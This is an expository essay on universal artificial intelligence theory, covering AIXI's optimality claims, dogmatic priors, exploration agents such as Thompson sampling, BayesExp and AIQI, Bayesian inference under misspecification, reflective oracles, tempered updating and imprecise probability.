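Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this last property does not distinguish good policies from bad ones, because every policy is Pareto optimal if the class contains all computable environments. For any policy, however foolish, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes any departure from it, so no other policy can do as well in every environment.

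According to Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, AIXI maximises expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments with the weights of the universal prior. It may do worse than another agent in any particular environment, but no agent has a higher average under those weights.

The plan for the mammograms is optimal in the same sense. Its expected loss is 48.8 for a woman with cancer, because it misses 36% of cancers, and 0.09 for a healthy woman. Treating everybody would lose only 20 for a woman with cancer, and treating nobody would lose nothing for a healthy woman, but neither policy does better overall when 1% of the women have cancer. If 20% of them had it, treating everybody would lose 12 on average, compared with 20 for treating nobody. The best plan with two tests would also change, since a woman with one positive result would already be well above the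 threshold.

The claim is true by definition, because AIXI is the policy that maximises this average. Legg and Hutter use the same average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI gets the highest possible score. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Someone who doubts that the weights suit our world has no reason to accept that standard. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. They reply that restricting the set of worlds would require further assumptions.

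Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors is a stronger guarantee, because it holds in each computable environment separately. Veness and colleagues show that it also applies to an agent's predictions of the environment's responses, whatever actions the agent takes. But it covers only responses to actions the agent actually takes. If a player never tries the new slot machine because they give too little weight to the hypothesis that it pays, they will predict the old machine's payouts correctly for the rest of the game but never learn that the new one pays every time.

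## When does correct weighting still lead to bad actions?

The player who never tries the new slot machine may be weighting her hypotheses correctly. Even if her model class contains the true environment and she updates exactly, she may never see the evidence that would correct a poor prior, because what she sees depends on what she does. A predictor under the same conditions recovers from a poor prior because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted.

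### A choice the agent can't undo

An agent could be in either of two environments where only the first action matters. In one, pressing left in round 1 brings a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and pressing right brings 0 in every round. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Leike and Hutter call the two outcomes heaven and hell. Both environments have short programs, so AIXI gives weight to both.

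An agent that presses left with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p$ per round in the first environment and $1-p$ in the second. In at least one of them, its expected reward is at most half of what is available. So no agent can be guaranteed to do well in every environment, the way Solomonoff's predictor is guaranteed to predict well on every computable source.

Suppose the agent gives the first environment a weight of 99.9% but is actually in the second. It presses left and gets 0, which rules out the first environment. From round 2 on, the agent is certain which environment it is in, but no action can help it any more. A predictor with the same weights on "all 1s" and "all 0s" would lose about 10 bits on the first bit and nothing after that.

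This agent had no chance to learn before it acted, but an agent can also go wrong when it has unlimited time to learn.

### The dogmatic prior

Give the agent two buttons and as many rounds as it likes. It considers two hypotheses:

- **Open:** left pays 1 with a probability of 20%, and right pays 1 every time.
- **Trap:** left pays as in Open, but the first press of right ends all rewards for good.

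Open is true, but the agent gives it a weight of only 10%. With $m$ rounds left, always pressing left has an expected reward of $0.2m$. Switching to right has an expected reward of $0.1 \times m + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1m$ under the agent's weights, so the agent presses left. Both hypotheses give the same probability that left yields a reward, so the results never change the weights, which are still 10% and 90% after a million rounds. The agent has had the correct probability for left's rewards from the start, but it has missed, on average, 80% of the reward it could have had.

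Having more pulls left made a doubtful slot machine more worth trying, because a failed test used up only one pull. Here a failed test loses all future reward, so a longer horizon raises the possible loss as fast as the possible gain.

Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* does the same to AIXI. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and start from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Construct an environment $\nu$ that gives every response the same probability as $\xi$ does while the agent follows $\pi$, and pays nothing forever once it deviates. In the version from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the new mixture is

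$$\xi' = (1-\varepsilon)\,\nu + \varepsilon\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. For any history $H$ in which the agent has followed $\pi$, $\nu(H) = \xi(H)$, so the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\nu(H)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\nu(H) + \varepsilon\,\xi(H)} = 1-\varepsilon,$$

the same as its prior weight. Now let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the *value* of a policy be its expected average future reward, with nearer rewards counting for more. Deviating from $\pi$ has a value of at most $\varepsilon \times 1 + (1-\varepsilon) \times 0 = \varepsilon$. So AIXI follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

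The new prior is still universal, since every computable environment keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its old weight. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a change like this adds at most 3.3 bits to a predictor's total loss, but it can greatly reduce an agent's reward. Leike and Hutter describe a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed bit, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for this policy, AIXI gets an average reward of 1/3 per round, while random guessing would get 1/2.

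It is hard to find a rule that excludes such priors, although Leike and Hutter call the reference machines that produce them unnatural. The dogmatic machine can run any ordinary program after a prefix of about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, or 4 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In the other direction, an ordinary machine needs an interpreter to run the dogmatic machine's programs. That interpreter mainly has to contain a program for the policy $\pi$, and this program is short when the policy is as simple as "always press left". Hutter's suggested limit of 100,000 bits on the interpreter's length would allow many simple dogmas.

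### Which claims about AIXI survive?

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem and argued that it could learn any learnable task. In 2015, he and Leike concluded that AIXI had no nontrivial optimality property left that was independent of the choice of prior.

AIXI is still Bayes-optimal for its own prior, so it gets the highest possible intelligence score if the test uses that prior. If the test uses a different universal prior, AIXI can score close to zero. For example, an environment could give no reward forever after the first action AIXI would choose, and maximum reward forever after any other first action. If the test gives this environment a weight of 99%, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does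 nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal prior. Pareto optimality doesn't set AIXI apart, because every policy is Pareto optimal.

Hutter's theorem about learning from another policy's data also still holds. Suppose another policy produces a history informative enough that some method could learn from it to act optimally, whichever environment in the class is true. Then the Bayes-optimal policy also learns to act optimally from that history. So the Bayesian agent can learn from informative data, but it may not explore enough to collect such data itself.

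The Bayes-optimal policy does eventually act optimally in some restricted classes of environments. One such class consists of environments with finitely many states in which the agent can always get back to any state. The result holds there if the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes.

### When the agent stops exploring

Even without a dogmatic prior, AIXI can miss reward it could have earned. Hutter conjectured that this shortfall, averaged over time, would go to zero in every computable environment. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

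Orseau's proof, as the thesis presents it, uses an environment in which the agent receives a reward of 1/2 in each round it stays put. Exploring leads to a long series of rounds with no reward. The later the agent starts exploring, the longer this series is, so if it explores in round $t$, its value is at most $1/t$.

Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent kept setting out on expeditions forever. Its forecasts of its own rewards converge to the truth, so before a late expedition it would expect almost no reward from it. The true environment is deterministic and assigns probability 1 to everything that has happened, so the agent's weight on it never falls below the prior weight $w$. Staying put is worth 1/2 in that environment, so the agent always expects at least $w/2$ from staying. Eventually this exceeds what it expects from another expedition, so it stops setting out.

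A second environment is identical up to that point, but exploring afterwards pays 1 in every round. The agent sees the same history, so it stops exploring here too, which is optimal under its own weights, and it gets 1/2 per round forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It occurs for every prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments.

### Thompson sampling

To do better, an agent has to explore more than its own expected reward justifies. The usual target is *asymptotic optimality*. At each point in the history, take the value of the best policy from there on and subtract the value of the agent's policy. An asymptotically optimal agent makes this gap vanish in every environment in the class, in one of three senses:

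| Kind | What goes to zero |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | the gap itself, with probability one |
| In mean | the expected gap |
| Weak | the average gap over all rounds so far, with probability one |

For example, a player who pulls the worse of two slot machines in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one in all other rounds, is weakly but not strongly optimal. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no computable agent is even weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

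*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a method William Thompson proposed for his problem of the two treatments. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights, and acts as if it were the true one. It does this for an *effective horizon*, the number of rounds that contains nearly all of the discounted future. (If each round counts 1% less than the one before, the first 459 rounds contain 99% of the discounted future.) The agent then draws again using the updated weights.

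The true environment's weight doesn't go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. If a false hypothesis predicts a better outcome, the agent eventually draws that too and tests the prediction. Leike and colleagues prove that this drives the expected gap to zero in every environment in a countable class.

Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, though. An agent may face a locked door that might open on any future day. However often it has found the door locked, it can't rule out that the door will open later, so it keeps drawing hypotheses that send it back. Each time it wastes two rounds, because it has committed to the hypothesis and doesn't turn around after the first, even though it could.

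In the two-button example, the agent draws Open with a probability of 10% each time and presses right as soon as it does. Its long-run reward per round compares with the Bayes-optimal agent's as follows:

| | If Open is true | If Trap is true | Average at 10% and 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes-optimal agent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Someone who knows the truth | 1 | 0.2 | 0.28 |

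If Trap is true, Thompson sampling is certain to press right eventually, which ends all rewards. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no action can earn anything after that, so the gap between it and the best policy from then on is zero.

Even without traps, the extra exploration can reduce the total reward a lot. Leike and colleagues describe a set of slot machines in which the first pays slightly less than 1 every time, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. If the first machine pays 0.99 and there are 100 others and 100 rounds, a Bayes-optimal player stays with the first machine and earns 1 less in total than it would have by always playing the best one. Thompson sampling searches for the best machine and earns about 50 less.

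*Regret* is the total loss compared with the best policy. In general it can grow in proportion to time, because one mistake may spoil every later round. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling's regret per round goes to zero if the environment is *recoverable* and the discounting meets some conditions. Roughly, an environment is recoverable if an agent that has behaved badly can switch to the best policy and from then on do almost as well as if it had followed that policy all along, which is not possible in Trap.

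### Exploring until something breaks

Other methods add exploration in a more targeted way. BayesExp, by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy, but checks how much it could expect to learn by exploring for one effective horizon. If the expected information is above a threshold, which falls over time, it spends that horizon learning as much as it can. In the two-button example, pressing right would show which hypothesis is true, which gives 0.47 bits of expected information when the weights are 10% and 90%. Pressing left teaches the agent nothing, so the expected information from pressing right stays the same, and BayesExp presses right once the threshold falls below 0.47 bits.

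BayesExp is weakly optimal. No deterministic policy can be strongly optimal, and Leike and colleagues left open whether a randomised one could be. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, a randomised agent that is strongly optimal. Inq's probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who also developed Inq, shows a drawback of such a guarantee. It proves that if an agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, then for any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability one the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The theorem assumes only that the agent can't get nearly maximal reward forever.

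Such an agent has to try everything infinitely often because, however badly an action has turned out so far, some computable environment fits the whole history and would highly reward that action from now on. If recognisable opportunities for self-destruction keep coming up, and each carries at least a fixed risk when taken, the agent's chance of surviving them all is zero. It has a chance of surviving only if the opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, since an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

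This makes asymptotic optimality seem like the wrong goal when mistakes are permanent. Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. The guarantee is modest because a mentor who never presses right won't teach Mentee what that button does.

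### Early experiments in a maze

The theorems concern the limit of infinite time. To see what the agents do in the first few hundred rounds, John Aslanides wrote AIXIjs, a program that runs approximations of them in a web browser. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reports results from a 10-by-10 maze with one hidden dispenser. An agent on the dispenser's tile has a 75% chance of getting 100 points each round. Stepping onto an empty tile loses 1 point, and bumping into a wall loses 10. The agent is given the layout but observes only which adjacent tiles are walls, and it starts with equal weight on every possible location for the dispenser. It plans by simulating 600 possible futures, each six rounds long. The results are averages over 50 runs for each agent.

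Thompson sampling did worse than the approximate Bayes-optimal agent. In Aslanides (2016), *AIXIJS*, the thesis behind the program, none of its 50 runs found the dispenser in the first 50 rounds. When the Thompson sampling agent draws a hypothesis, it chooses a tile, walks there and waits to see if it gives a reward, which is a slow way to search a maze. If the tile is more than six steps away, the agent doesn't plan far enough ahead to include the reward. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps moving, because each tile that gives no reward shifts weight to the tiles it hasn't visited. When both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and looked ten rounds ahead, the difference shrank, since planning in one environment takes less computation than planning in the mixture. Thompson sampling still did better than the standard method of Q-learning with random exploration.

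The Bayes-optimal agent largely stopped exploring after about 150 rounds. In a larger maze with several dispensers, it settled for a poor one in the lower part and never found a better one near the top, much as Orseau's result would suggest. How much it explored depended on its hypotheses. When it treated every tile as a separate possible dispenser, it searched more of the maze, because finding one no longer ruled out others. (The thesis reports that this lowered its average reward, and the later paper that it raised it.)

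These results illustrate that an agent with a guarantee for the infinite future can be the worse choice for the first few hundred rounds. They don't contradict the theorems. The mazes were small and had no traps, and a planner that looks six rounds ahead is a poor approximation of any of the ideal agents.

### An agent without a model of its environment

All these agents weigh hypotheses about the environment. AIQI, the agent in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), instead uses Bayes' rule to weigh predictors of its own reward. Each predictor estimates how much reward AIQI will collect over a fixed number of rounds if it takes a given action now and then carries on as usual. AIQI combines these predictions in a weighted mixture and updates the weights when the actual totals come in. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, but with a small fixed probability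 it picks an action at random. It doesn't simulate the environment or plan ahead.

Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, AIQI's parameters can be set so that, with probability one, its gap eventually stays within $\varepsilon$, whichever environment in the class is true. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this for a tolerance below 1/4. AIQI's value in the mixture also ends up within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's. The gap may never close completely, because AIQI never stops exploring at random.

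The proof assumes that AIQI's model class contains the true predictor of its own rewards. This is hard to satisfy because those rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictors. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a theoretical device called a reflective oracle, which allows hypotheses to refer to the agent using them. AIQI also may not learn to act optimally from a history that another policy produced, even when AIXI would, because it learns what its actions would be worth if it kept behaving like that policy.

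AIQI doesn't avoid traps either. In Kim and Lee's proof, with a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount of 1% per round, it acts at random in at most one round in 10,000. With two buttons, half of those random actions press right. Even if AIQI otherwise always pressed left, Trap would end its rewards after about 20,000 rounds on average. The guarantee allows this because, with that discount, rewards thousands of rounds away count for almost nothing.

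## What happens if the true environment is not among the hypotheses?

The guarantees for Thompson sampling and AIQI, and the theorem that a mixture's predictions converge to the truth, all require the true environment to have some weight. This condition can fail even in an ordinary clinic. Suppose that every woman who has a mammogram today tests positive. If the only hypotheses are "cancer" and "healthy", Bayes' rule gives the thirtieth woman a 7.8% chance of cancer, the same as the first. By then anyone would suspect the machine, but Bayes' rule can't give any weight to a faulty machine because it isn't among the hypotheses.

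We can add the hypothesis that the machine is faulty and reports "positive" for everyone, giving it a weight of 1/1000 and the rest to the hypothesis that the machine works. A working machine gives a positive result for 10.3% of women, so each consecutive positive multiplies the odds of a fault by 1/0.103, or about 9.7.

| Positives in a row | Weight of "faulty machine" | First patient's chance of cancer |
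| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 48% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 99% | 1.1% |

After five positive results, the first patient's probability of having cancer is nearly back to the initial 1%, because the other women's results have made hers uninformative. On a normal day, the extra hypothesis has almost no effect on a patient's probability.

It only helps with this one fault, though. Suppose that a loose connection makes the machine report "positive" at random half the time, whether or not the woman has cancer. The first negative result rules out "always positive", and from then on the doctor is certain that the machine works. He gives every woman who tests positive a 7.8% chance of cancer when the correct figure is 1%, and further results can't change this. His hypotheses are *misspecified*, meaning that the true environment is not in the model class.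 Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally doesn't cure misspecification.

### Near-certainty in a falsehood

The weights still have to go somewhere. Each observation adds to the log loss of every hypothesis, and in the long run the weight gathers on the one with the lowest average loss. If the observations come from $\mu$, the average extra loss of a hypothesis $\nu$ compared with $\mu$ itself is

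$$D(\mu \,\|\, \nu) = \sum_x \mu(x) \log_2 \frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}$$

bits per observation. This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of $\nu$ from $\mu$. It is zero if both give the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

Take a fair coin, and suppose the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 30% of the time or 60% of the time, with equal weights. The divergence is 0.126 bits for the first and 0.029 bits for the second, so the second gains about 0.096 bits per toss. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds in its favour are

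$$\left(\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.7}\right)^{50} \approx 800 : 1.$$

The mixture now gives 99.9% of its weight to a false hypothesis, and it will go on predicting heads with a probability of about 60%. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so a weight of 99.9% means that 0.6 fits the data far better than 0.3, though both may fit badly.

If two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the weights never settle. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, discuss a fair coin when the only hypotheses are that its probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.8. Each extra head over tails multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four. More than a third of runs of 100 tosses split 55 to 45 or wider, which gives odds of at least a million to one for one of two equally wrong hypotheses. Later tosses may reverse those odds.

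According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk was the first to study posterior weights under misspecification, in 1966. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove a general theorem for independent observations from a fixed source. It shows that the weight concentrates near the member with the smallest divergence if the prior puts enough weight close to that member and the class is not too complex, in a sense adapted to misspecification. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show by example that the usual condition on the prior is not sufficient by itself.

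The closest hypothesis can still be right about the quantity of interest. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that someone fitting a curve to noisy data can find the right curve even if she wrongly assumes that the noise is normally distributed. But her stated uncertainty may be wrong. Suppose a clerk enters every test result twice and the hypotheses treat all entries as independent. The estimated share of positives is correct on average, but the posterior is too narrow, so an interval that should contain the true share 95% of the time contains it only about 83% of the time.

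For predictions, Veness and colleagues give a bound that covers both cases. Over $n$ observations, the mixture's expected total squared error is at most

$$\min_\nu \left\{ \ln \frac{1}{w_\nu} + D_n(\mu \,\|\, \nu) \right\},$$

where $D_n$ is the divergence over all $n$ observations together, in natural logarithms. The first term is the cost of the prior, which appeared in the earlier bounds. The second is zero if $\nu$ is true. For the fair coin and the hypothesis 0.6, the bound after 100 tosses is $0.69 + 2.04 = 2.73$, and the actual error is about 2. Both keep growing in proportion to the number of tosses. If the divergence grows more slowly than $n$, the average error goes to zero even though no hypothesis is exactly true.

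### Worse than the best hypothesis

If the true environment is not among the hypotheses, the mixture's total log loss still exceeds that of its best member by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, where $w$ is that member's prior weight. By other measures, the mixture can do much worse than its best member.

Grünwald and Langford prove this for *classifiers*, rules that sort cases into two kinds, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. One good classifier is wrong 20% of the time. Infinitely many bad ones are right about every easy case and guess at random on the hard ones. If 70% of cases are hard, each bad one is wrong 35% of the time.

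With 10,000 cases, about 7,000 are hard. Among the first $2^{7000}$ or so bad classifiers, one will probably have guessed all of these correctly by luck. If prior weights fall off slowly along the list, this classifier's low prior weight counts against it by about 7,000 bits, and its errors add almost nothing. The good classifier made about 2,000 mistakes, and its log loss is about 7,220 bits. The lucky classifier therefore gets more posterior weight, but it is still wrong on 35% of new cases. More data lowers its weight, but by then another bad classifier further down the list has guessed the hard cases correctly. The Bayesian's error rate therefore stays near 35% however many cases she sees. This happens because the hypotheses are misspecified. Each assumes that its classifier is equally likely to err on every case, when in fact some cases are easy and others are hard.

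That example is artificial, so Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same problem in the everyday task of fitting a curve. They tossed a coin for each data point. On heads, they drew $x$ at random and set $y$ to random noise around zero. On tails, they set the point to exactly $(0, 0)$. Every hypothesis assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The Bayesian posterior moved to needlessly complicated curves, even though the points at the origin lie exactly on the best curve, the flat line $y = 0$. Without those points, it did very well. In a related experiment with 50 input variables, the posterior's squared error stayed about three times that of the best hypothesis until about the hundredth data point, and then the posterior slowly recovered.

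The log loss in these experiments was excellent, sometimes better than that of the best single hypothesis. A mixture of many wiggly curves can imitate noise that varies from place to place, which no single hypothesis in the class allows. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who cares about log loss but may be a poor choice for other purposes. This problem can't arise if the class already contains every mixture of its members. In the coin example, giving 0.3 a weight of 1/3 and 0.6 a weight of 2/3 *on every toss* would predict heads with a probability of exactly 1/2. Bayes' rule won't keep the weights at those values, because each hypothesis assigns the coin one bias for all tosses. For standard curve fitting, adding all the mixtures would make the class impractically large.

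### When the agent chooses the data

For an agent, the closest hypothesis also depends on what it does. Say the left button pays 50% of the time and the right button 90%, and the agent considers two false hypotheses:

| | Left pays | Right pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 50% | 90% |
| First hypothesis | 60% | 50% |
| Second hypothesis | 10% | 90% |

An agent that gives the first hypothesis a weight of 99.9%, and always presses the button that looks better for the next round, starts with left. Left pays half the time, which is closer to the first hypothesis's 60% than to the second's 10%, so the results tend to favour the first hypothesis. Ten wins in 20 presses multiply its odds by about 18,000. An unlucky start can make the agent try the right button, but the chance that it never does is above 95%. Whereas the agent with the dogmatic prior merely saw no evidence against its mistake,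 this one keeps seeing evidence for it. If it had started with equal weights, it would have pressed right, and the results would have favoured the second hypothesis. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models AI systems as misspecified agents of this kind and studies which behaviours can persist by producing data that seem to justify them.

### AIXI in a world with other AIXIs

AIXI's class contains every computable environment, but the true environment may not be computable. No program can calculate AIXI's choices, so an environment that contains a second AIXI, for example as a trading partner, is outside the class. So is a world in which AIXI itself is one of the objects. Real agents have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a computer can't hold a complete model of a world that includes itself and other computers as powerful.

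Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't think the game is simulating him. They study *joint AIXI*, an agent that also predicts its own actions. It applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history, so a hypothesis gains weight by predicting both the agent's actions and the environment's responses.

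Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple environment, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing 1 and 0 for pressing 0. AIXI's own mixture learns this rule whatever the agent does. If the rule has a prior weight of 1/1000, the mixture's total loss in predicting the rewards is at most 10 bits. For joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter prove that some sequence of actions makes this loss infinite.

The proof uses a result about Solomonoff's predictor on sequences in which every bit appears twice. The predictor learns to predict the second bit of each pair if we adjust its probabilities to add up to one, but it can fail without that adjustment. With the adjustment, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions, as long as the responses never stop. It is an open question whether the same holds for environments that involve chance.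 No program can produce the actions that cause the failure, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them.

### Hypotheses that contain the predictor

Wyeth and Hutter prefer to solve this by enlarging the class with reflective oracles, which Kim and Lee also use in their proof about AIQI. A reflective oracle answers questions like "Will this program print a 1 with a probability above 50%?", even about programs that consult the oracle. A program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of the answer, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering "yes" half the time, so the program prints a 1 exactly half the time. With such an oracle, a program can sample from the Bayesian mixture's predictions, so the mixture belongs to its own class.

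Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that this mixture can learn a rule for part of the data even when nothing in the class describes the rest. Such a rule might be that every second bit repeats the one before, or that the chance of a 1 lies between two computable limits. The proof uses a second predictor that copies the mixture's predictions and corrects them only where they break the rule. This predictor is also in the class, so the mixture's loss can exceed its loss by only a limited number of bits. If the mixture kept breaking the rule by the same margin, its expected extra loss would eventually pass this limit.

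By a similar argument, the mixture is *calibrated* on every sequence. Roughly, if it puts the chance of a 1 between 55% and 65% often enough, the share of 1s on those occasions ends up in that range. The mixture of 0.3 and 0.6 is not calibrated, because it predicts a 60% chance of heads forever when heads comes up half the time, and no hypothesis in its class could correct the mistake.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build an agent whose hypotheses are whole *universes*. Each universe includes the agent as well as its surroundings, so the agent is uncertain about its own future actions and predicts them along with everything else. The hypothesis class includes every computable universe and universes that contain such agents. These agents can therefore predict one another consistently, without an infinite regress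 of "I think that you think that I think".

Meulemans and colleagues' agents treat their own actions as evidence about what other agents will do. For example, two identical copies of an agent might each have to decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5. A causal decision theorist defects, because defecting gets it more points whatever the other copy does. Meulemans and colleagues' agent may cooperate, because it expects its copy to decide as it does. The simplicity prior favors this expectation, since one program that runs twice is shorter than two different programs.

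Anyone who thinks refusing the kitten because of the parasite was a mistake will see this evidential reasoning as a defect. The agent's inferences from its own actions are only as reliable as its hypotheses about why it acts. All the constructions with reflective oracles also assume unlimited computation.

### Letting the evidence count for less

Statisticians with ordinary computers often use *tempered* updating. They raise each likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 before multiplying:

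$$w(h \mid E) \propto w_h \, P(E \mid h)^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the weights never change. A value in between can correct for double counting, as with the clerk who enters every result twice. If a woman has one positive mammogram but two entries, the usual calculation gives her a 41% chance of cancer. Raising each likelihood to the power 1/2 makes the two entries count as one result and brings the answer back to 7.8%.

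We can work out the exponent in that example because we know what is wrong, but in most applications we can't. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses the exponent according to how well the hypotheses favoured so far predict the next data point. In the example with points at the origin, it chose about 0.4, and the fitted curve was much better. Choosing the exponent by Bayesian methods failed in their experiments. Another idea is to compare the real data with data simulated from the updated model, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that one such check can't distinguish between exponents in a standard linear model. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) still describe the choice of exponent as an open question. They also find that the usual large-sample behaviour no longer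 holds when the exponent falls to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 observations.

When the hypotheses are right, tempering slows learning, since an exponent of 1/2 doubles the data needed to reach the same confidence. It also can't supply a missing hypothesis. For the fair coin, an exponent of 1/2 reduces the odds on 0.6 after 100 tosses from 800:1 to 28:1, but after another 100 tosses they are back at 800:1. A more flexible method replaces the log loss with a different measure of fit, such as one that gives outliers less influence. Jewson warns that the scale of the new measure is arbitrary and that this scale determines how confident the posterior looks.

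### A set of probabilities

If we don't know how to weigh two hypotheses, we could decline to weigh them. In this approach, called *imprecise probability*, a belief is a set of probability distributions. Isaac Levi called a closed, convex set of this kind a *credal set*. A common decision rule is to choose the action with the best worst case over the set. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this rule follows from natural axioms about preferences, much as maximising expected utility follows from other axioms. Unlike a single distribution, the set can also leave part of the world undescribed.

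Suppose the doctor refuses to put a weight on "faulty machine" and updates each hypothesis separately. After two positives, a patient's chance of cancer is 41% if the machine works and 1% if it is faulty. With the losses from the earlier example, the worst-case loss is 14 if he treats her and 41 if he doesn't, so he treats her. He would do so even if every woman tested that day had been positive twice, because without weights he can't use the other women's results to conclude that the machine is faulty.

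*Infra-Bayesianism* is a more elaborate version of this approach. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent keeps a record of the expected reward from those futures under each member of the set, so that its later choices agree with its original plan. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a small agent of this kind on two slot machines, one paying 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign weights to "safe" and "risky" worlds. The table gives the median regret in each case.

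| Share of risky worlds | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian, correct prior | Bayesian, 1% weight on "risky" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | the same as the correct prior |

So the set protects against a bad prior, but in mostly safe worlds the agent that uses it has about a hundred times the regret of the Bayesian agent. This experiment tests the choice of weights more than misspecification, because the Bayesian agent included the risky worlds among its hypotheses. In another experiment, the agent knew only that the first machine's chance of paying was between 30% and 70% and the second's between 40% and 80%, and that both could change every round. It always chose the second machine, and would have continued even if the first had paid more often for a long time, because an adversary could be luring it into switching.

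Wyeth and Hutter interpret the probability lost to silent programs as ignorance. Under this interpretation, Solomonoff's predictor already contains something like a credal set. After the toy machine had printed 010, the probability of a 1 was 17/26, the probability of a 0 was 1/26, and the remaining 8/26 was missing. If the missing part could belong to either, the probability of a 1 is anywhere from 65% to 96%. Wyeth and Hutter calculate expected utility with a *Choquet integral*, a kind of average that counts the missing part at its worst value. If the agent's utility is a sum of rewards that are never negative, this gives the same values as interpreting silence as death. For other goals, the Choquet integral is sometimes easier to compute. This approach only represents ignorance about silent programs, so it doesn't help when every program on the list keeps making confident, wrong predictions.

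### Checking the list against the data

Bayes' rule can't show that every hypothesis is bad, but we can test each hypothesis against the data on its own, without a rival. If the favourite hypothesis were right and the coin landed heads 60% of the time, 1,000 tosses would give about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of about 15. The coin is actually fair and gives about 500, which is more than six standard deviations lower. In the clinic, five positives in a row have a probability of about 1 in 86,000 if the machine works.

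For more complicated models, statisticians simulate data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look unusual by comparison. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) applies such a test to three simulated regression problems. The test rejected the misspecified models but not the correct ones.

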